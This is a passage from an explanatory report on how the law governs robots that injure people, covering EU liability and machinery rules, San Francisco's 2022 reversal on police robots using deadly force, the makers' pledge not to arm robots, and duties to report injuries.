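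The directive also makes a company that substantially modifies a robot liable as its manufacturer. For example, a security firm that rewrote a robot's rules on force might take on the manufacturer's responsibilities. But liability under the directive still requires a defect, so the victim of a sensible rescue that goes wrong may get no compensation.

The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 20 January 2027, sets safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before they sell a machine. If a safety function relies on machine learning and can change its own behaviour, an outside body has to assess it. The machine must also record data about the function's safety decisions, which must remain available for a year. These records could help investigators work out why a robot pushed someone. However, the regulation excludes machines designed specifically for police or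 military use.

The ISO standard for robots that can lose their balance is due by mid-2028. It covers industrial robots, so it won't directly settle how a humanoid should behave at a fair or on a police patrol. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but a court may use one as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done.

### San Francisco's vote on lethal robots

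A 2021 California law, AB 481, requires police to get approval from their local elected body before using military equipment, which includes remote-controlled ground vehicles. San Francisco's police therefore had to ask the city's Board of Supervisors to approve a policy for their robots.

On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and officers could not stop the threat by de-escalation or other kinds of force. Police Magazine's *San Francisco Police Can Now Use Robots for Potentially Deadly Force* (2022) reports that the police had 17 robots and were considering attaching explosives to them. In a department statement, police chief William Scott called lethal robots "a last resort option". The robots were remote-controlled, but *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict* (2023) notes that much of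 the press coverage confused them with autonomous weapons.

After a public backlash, the board reversed its decision on 6 December. According to Government Fleet, it changed the policy to prohibit deadly force by robots and sent the question back to a committee for further debate.

San Francisco's ban on deadly force by police robots appears to remain in place. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still cites the ordinance that came out of the 2022 debate, and the department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* limits officers to the uses it lists. But the 2022 reversal concerned deadly force, so it did not settle whether a robot could use tear gas or pin someone down.

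Governing reports that a Massachusetts bill to ban armed robots failed in the 2023–2024 session. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a similar bill because he thought police sometimes need remote-controlled robots to use less-lethal force. A New York state bill would also ban unarmed police robots that might injure someone, and was still pending when Governing published its article. Federal aviation rules already prohibit armed drones, according to Isaacs and colleagues, but these rules apply only to outdoor airspace, so they don't cover drones that carry pepper gel inside a school.

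### A moratorium, a pledge or permission

The Policing Project proposes a moratorium on the use of force by police robots. During the moratorium, a task force would decide what safeguards armed robots would need and could propose removing legal immunity when reckless or negligent use of one injures someone. If that immunity were removed, a victim of unintended harm could claim compensation without finding an almost identical earlier case.

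In 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other companies made a voluntary pledge not to arm their general-purpose robots and to review customers' planned uses. Jenkins doubts that companies could easily stop buyers from adding weapons later, and expects that at least a few manufacturers would be willing to sell armed robots. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should vet police customers and be able to disable a robot that police misuse. Boston Dynamics has also supported legislation, including the failed Massachusetts bill.

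In a third approach, used by AB 481, elected officials approve particular uses and police must report them. Isaacs and colleagues prefer that police robots never carry weapons, but they describe safeguards for places that allow armed robots. An operator would have to try de-escalation and get a supervisor's approval before firing. Independent investigators would review every use of force and publish their findings.

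These approaches would treat the same event very differently:

| Event | Moratorium on police force | Makers' pledge | Permission with reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police attach a bomb to a robot | Prohibited | The maker should refuse to help | Allowed only if the policy permits it |
| Police drive a robot onto a suspect | Prohibited | Not covered, because there is no weapon | Allowed only if the policy permits it |
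| A police patrol robot accidentally hits a passer-by | Not prevented | Not covered | May appear in a report |
| A robot at a show kicks a child | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

In 2024 police in Lubbock, Texas, used a robot to spray tear gas into a room where a suspect was hiding. When he ran out, the operators drove the robot onto him and pinned him down, according to Governing. A rule that bans only weapons would not cover this kind of force, even though a heavy robot on someone's chest can stop them breathing.

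The pledge does the least about unintended harm. Unitree signed it, and when one of the company's robots later kicked out the girl's teeth in Xiangyang, the incident did not break the pledge because nobody had armed the robot. A moratorium would prevent more injuries, but only those caused by police use of force, and it would prevent any rescue that required force against an attacker. Permission with reporting could provide evidence of how often robots hurt people, if the reports were complete and on time.

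San Francisco supervisor Dean Preston said in May 2024 that the police had failed to provide the annual report required by AB 481, according to 48 Hills' *SF cops haven’t disclosed the latest in military gear* (2024). The supervisors use that report to decide whether to renew their approval. When the report appeared, it showed that officers had used robots for search warrants and wanted to buy a robot dog, according to 48 Hills' *Cops used robots for search warrants, and now want a robot dog* (2024).

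### Which injuries must be reported

AB 481 requires police to summarize each year how they used their equipment, what complaints they received and whether anyone broke the policy. The San Francisco Police Department's *AB 481 2025 Annual Report* (2026) also lists costs, planned purchases and a public meeting within 30 days of the report's release. After New York City amended its own disclosure law in 2025, the NYPD wrote *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), a separate policy for tactical robots, including the robot dog Digidog.

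For other robots, the duty to report an injury depends mainly on where the robot was working and who got hurt. These are some of the main American and European rules:

| Incident | Who must report it | To whom, and when |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless car hits a pedestrian on an American road | The company that makes or operates it | NHTSA, within five days under its June 2025 order |
| A robot kills an American worker or puts one in hospital | The employer | The workplace safety regulator, within 8 hours for a death or 24 hours for a hospital admission |
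| A company learns that a consumer robot sold in the US may have a dangerous defect | The maker, importer, distributor or retailer | The Consumer Product Safety Commission, within 24 hours |
| A consumer robot kills or seriously injures someone in the EU | The maker | National authorities, without undue delay |

Many smaller injuries fall outside these rules. If a security robot in an American shopping centre knocks over a customer and bruises her, the operator may not have to tell any regulator unless the incident reveals a reportable defect. Her injury might then be missing from the counts of minor injuries that researchers need to compare robots.
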